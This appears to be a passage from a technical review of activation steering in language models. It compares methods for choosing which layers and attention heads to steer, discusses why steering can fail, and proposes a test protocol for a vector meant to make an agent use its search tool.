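Trying every layer is slow, so researchers look for ways to choose layers from the training activations alone. *TopoSteer* treats the differences at each layer as points and measures the total length of the shortest tree of lines that connects them. It picks the layers with the greatest length, where the differences are most spread out. Nguyen and colleagues compared this method with choosing layers at random, with using a separation score alone, and with LayerNavigator, an earlier method that adds the separation score to an agreement score. They steered one, two or three layers at once in five models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and averaged the probability of the intended answer over six personality traits.

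Choosing layers by separation alone did worse than choosing them at random in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and number of layers, though some gaps were tiny. The main version of *TopoSteer* beat LayerNavigator in seven combinations, lost in seven and tied in one. A variant that first scales all the differences to the same length won in ten, lost in four and tied in one. Its largest gain was on Qwen2.5-3B with three layers, where it reached 79.7%, compared with 66.2% for LayerNavigator.

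The variant ignores the size of the differences, so its success counts against the paper's argument that their size matters. Its success also seems to conflict with Braun's finding that steering tends to fail when the differences point in more varied directions, because a longer tree means more varied directions once all the differences have the same length. However, Braun compared datasets at a single layer, while *TopoSteer* compares layers for a single dataset, and the same relationship may not hold for both. Either score is a reasonable way to shorten the list of layers to test, but the remaining layers still need to be tested.

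### The best layers change from input to input

The best layers to steer may differ from input to input. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B on the same kind of yes-or-no questions. For each input, they tried all 4,960 sets of three layers and kept the one that most raised the probability of the intended answer. They compared this with two fixed sets, one from LayerNavigator and one made up of the layers with the highest average effects on the test inputs themselves. The table shows the rise in percentage points for some of the traits, excluding inputs where the intended answer already had a probability of at least 99%.

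| Model and trait | LayerNavigator | Fixed set chosen on the test inputs | Best set for each input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, cognitive enhancement | 15.7 | 29.9 | 38.9 |
| Llama, desire to create allies | 25.0 | 39.1 | 40.1 |
| Aya, maximizing impact on the world | 4.2 | 7.1 | 21.4 |
| Aya, conscientiousness | −9.1 | 39.2 | 40.3 |

The last column is necessarily the highest because it reports the best of 4,960 attempts, chosen using the intended answer. The way the researchers chose the layers also explains why an input's own best layers did better than those of another input with the same intended answer. More convincing evidence comes from a small network trained to predict good layers from the text of the prompt. On new inputs, without seeing the answers, it achieved an average of 93% of the best possible rise in Llama and 65% in Aya.

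Some of this may come from the network detecting whether "Yes" or "No" was the intended answer. In Llama, the fixed sets chosen on the test inputs raised the probability of the intended answer when that answer was "Yes" but often lowered it when the answer was "No". The layers may therefore differ partly in which word they make more likely.

Steering a fixed set of layers can turn right answers into wrong ones. Steering one layer did this 12 times in 2,400 test cases. Steering five layers turned 249 right answers into wrong ones and corrected only 228. Of the 206 inputs where the model strongly favored the unwanted answer, 155 kept that answer under every method tested for choosing layers, though Nelwan and Wicaksono used only two preset steering strengths.

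Side effects were also uneven. When the researchers asked the steered models to explain their answers, perplexity rose by more than 100 in 942 cases. All but 27 of these came from one trait in Llama, and 624 of those came from steering five layers. Averaging over all traits would have made this look like a moderate loss of fluency everywhere.

### Heads that can be read but not steered

The choice of attention heads raises the same problem. In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) asked three models to answer math problems without showing their work. For each head, they subtracted the average activation before wrong answers from the average before right ones. Most heads carried some information about whether the answer would be correct. But steering the heads from which a probe best predicted correctness lowered accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, from 40.8% to 23.6%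 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 53.8% to 30.6% in Qwen3-4B.

*COMPASS* instead ranks heads by their expected effect on the output. The researchers counted which tokens began right and wrong answers. Right answers often began with "To", as in "To find the total", while wrong ones often began with a dollar sign. A head scores highly if pushing along its direction would make the tokens that begin right answers more likely. The researchers then steered the eight highest-scoring heads in a narrow band of late layers.

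| Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| MATH-500, no steering | 40.8% |
| MATH-500, chosen heads and direction | 45.0% |
| MATH-500, random heads from the same layers | 41.1% |
| MATH-500, chosen heads, random direction | 39.7% |
| GSM8K, no steering | 65.0% |
| GSM8K, eight heads | 83.7% |
| GSM8K, one head | 75.1% |
| GSM8K, direction reversed | 46.8% |

GSM8K is a set of easier, grade-school problems. The controls are good evidence that both the heads and the direction matter, but it is less clear whether the direction represents correctness. The steered models started with "To" and then worked the problem out, so steering may simply start a derivation. In Llama, the best band was the last layer alone, where steering can affect little besides the scores of the next token, as with tool names. Writing "To" at the start of the answer would be a useful comparison.

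Linear probes may be part of the reason readable heads make poor targets. In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) ranked heads with a trained nonlinear encoder. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top 48 hardly overlapped with the 48 that a linear probe chose. Across the models tested, steering the encoder's chosen heads improved truthfulness scores by an average of 20% over the probe-based method. The method also steered higher-ranked heads more strongly, so the choice of heads may not explain the whole gain. Still, the encoder's ranking also measures decodability, which suggests that decodability can be useful for choosing heads when the decoder is good enough.

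### Whether unreliable steering means a distributed behavior

Braun takes unreliable steering as a sign that adding a constant vector is too simple for how the model represents some behaviors. This is different from claiming that the behaviors are distributed. A behavior spread over many units or heads can still be easy to steer, as with the ten small heads. The answers in most of these tests were also a single token, so there was no long reasoning text to interfere with steering. Steering might also fail for several other reasons.

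The direction may be badly estimated. Bhattarai and Alhanai simulated activations that contained a known direction mixed with other features. Their separation ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched the true direction. Every simulated case had a single correct direction, so poor separation there did not mean that the feature lacked one. Braun's results are probably not due to too few examples, since for most datasets the vector from 150 examples had a similarity above 0.95 to the vector from 500. But adding examples does not remove a consistent error, such as one caused by a topic that always accompanies the behavior.

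The representation may be curved, in which case the right direction depends on where the activation starts, and one vector can't fit the whole range. It may also have several parts. Tan and colleagues suggest that what a researcher calls one behavior may be several behaviors inside the model. For example, questions about taking risks might mix money and health, and a vector averaged over both could suit neither. A researcher can check this by grouping similar differences and building a vector for each group.

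Braun used layer 13 for all 36 datasets, following Tan and colleagues, so some behaviors that could not be steered there might be steerable in another layer.

Finally, the model may already give one answer nearly all the probability. In Nelwan and Wicaksono's tests, the intended answer started with a probability of at least 99% for 42% of Llama's inputs and 80% of Aya's. When a probability is near 0% or 100%, changing the lead barely moves it. Adding 2 to the lead raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but raises 99% only to 99.9%. An extreme starting probability can explain why steering does not flip a choice, but not why the lead moves the wrong way.

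| Possible cause | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| Badly estimated direction | Cleaner or more varied examples make the same site reliable |
| Several parts | Separate vectors work on separate groups of inputs |
| Curved representation | The best direction changes steadily with the starting activation |
| Wrong site | Another layer or set of heads works on held-out inputs |
| Certainty | Failures are mostly inputs with a large lead before steering |

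Any of these could make steering fail for a decision that depends on five heads. A researcher still has to patch increasingly large groups of components before claiming that a behavior is spread over them.

### A test protocol

Suppose someone claims to have a vector that makes an agent use its search tool. These tests would show how far to trust it.

1. Use held-out inputs. Build the vector on one set of requests, choose the layer and strength on a second, and report results on a third, with some changes of wording and system prompt. With 100 test inputs, an anti-steerable share of 35% has a margin of error of about 9 points. With 500, the margin is about 4.
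2. Record the result for each input. Report the spread of Δm, the anti-steerable share, and the flips toward and away from search. Then break these down by the starting lead and by incidental features, such as the tool's position in the list.
3. Run a matched random control with many random vectors, and report their range as well as their average. Add vectors built from shuffled labels as a harder control to beat.
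4. Run a positive control, which the grid-world study lacked. Use the same code to add a vector that already works in this model.
5. Compare with a prompt. Ask the model to search and count the same outcomes. In the *COMPASS* experiments, a prompt for step-by-step reasoning reached 83.4% on GSM8K in Llama, almost the same as steering, and it beat steering by 8 points in Gemma4-12B. The real advantage of steering was shorter answers, so a prompt for brief working would have been a fairer rival.
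6. Sweep the strength in both directions and measure side effects at each step. Report positive and negative strengths separately, because a vector that can only suppress searches still gives a positive slope when a single line covers both.
7. Steer the agent through whole tasks. If steering produces the intended choice 90% of the time and a task needs ten such choices, all ten will come out right in only about 35% of runs, assuming the errors are independent. Count invalid calls, later reversals and finished tasks, and compare them with runs without steering. Look closely at actions that the agent cannot undo, since a single anti-steerable input at such a step can matter more than the average over all the others.
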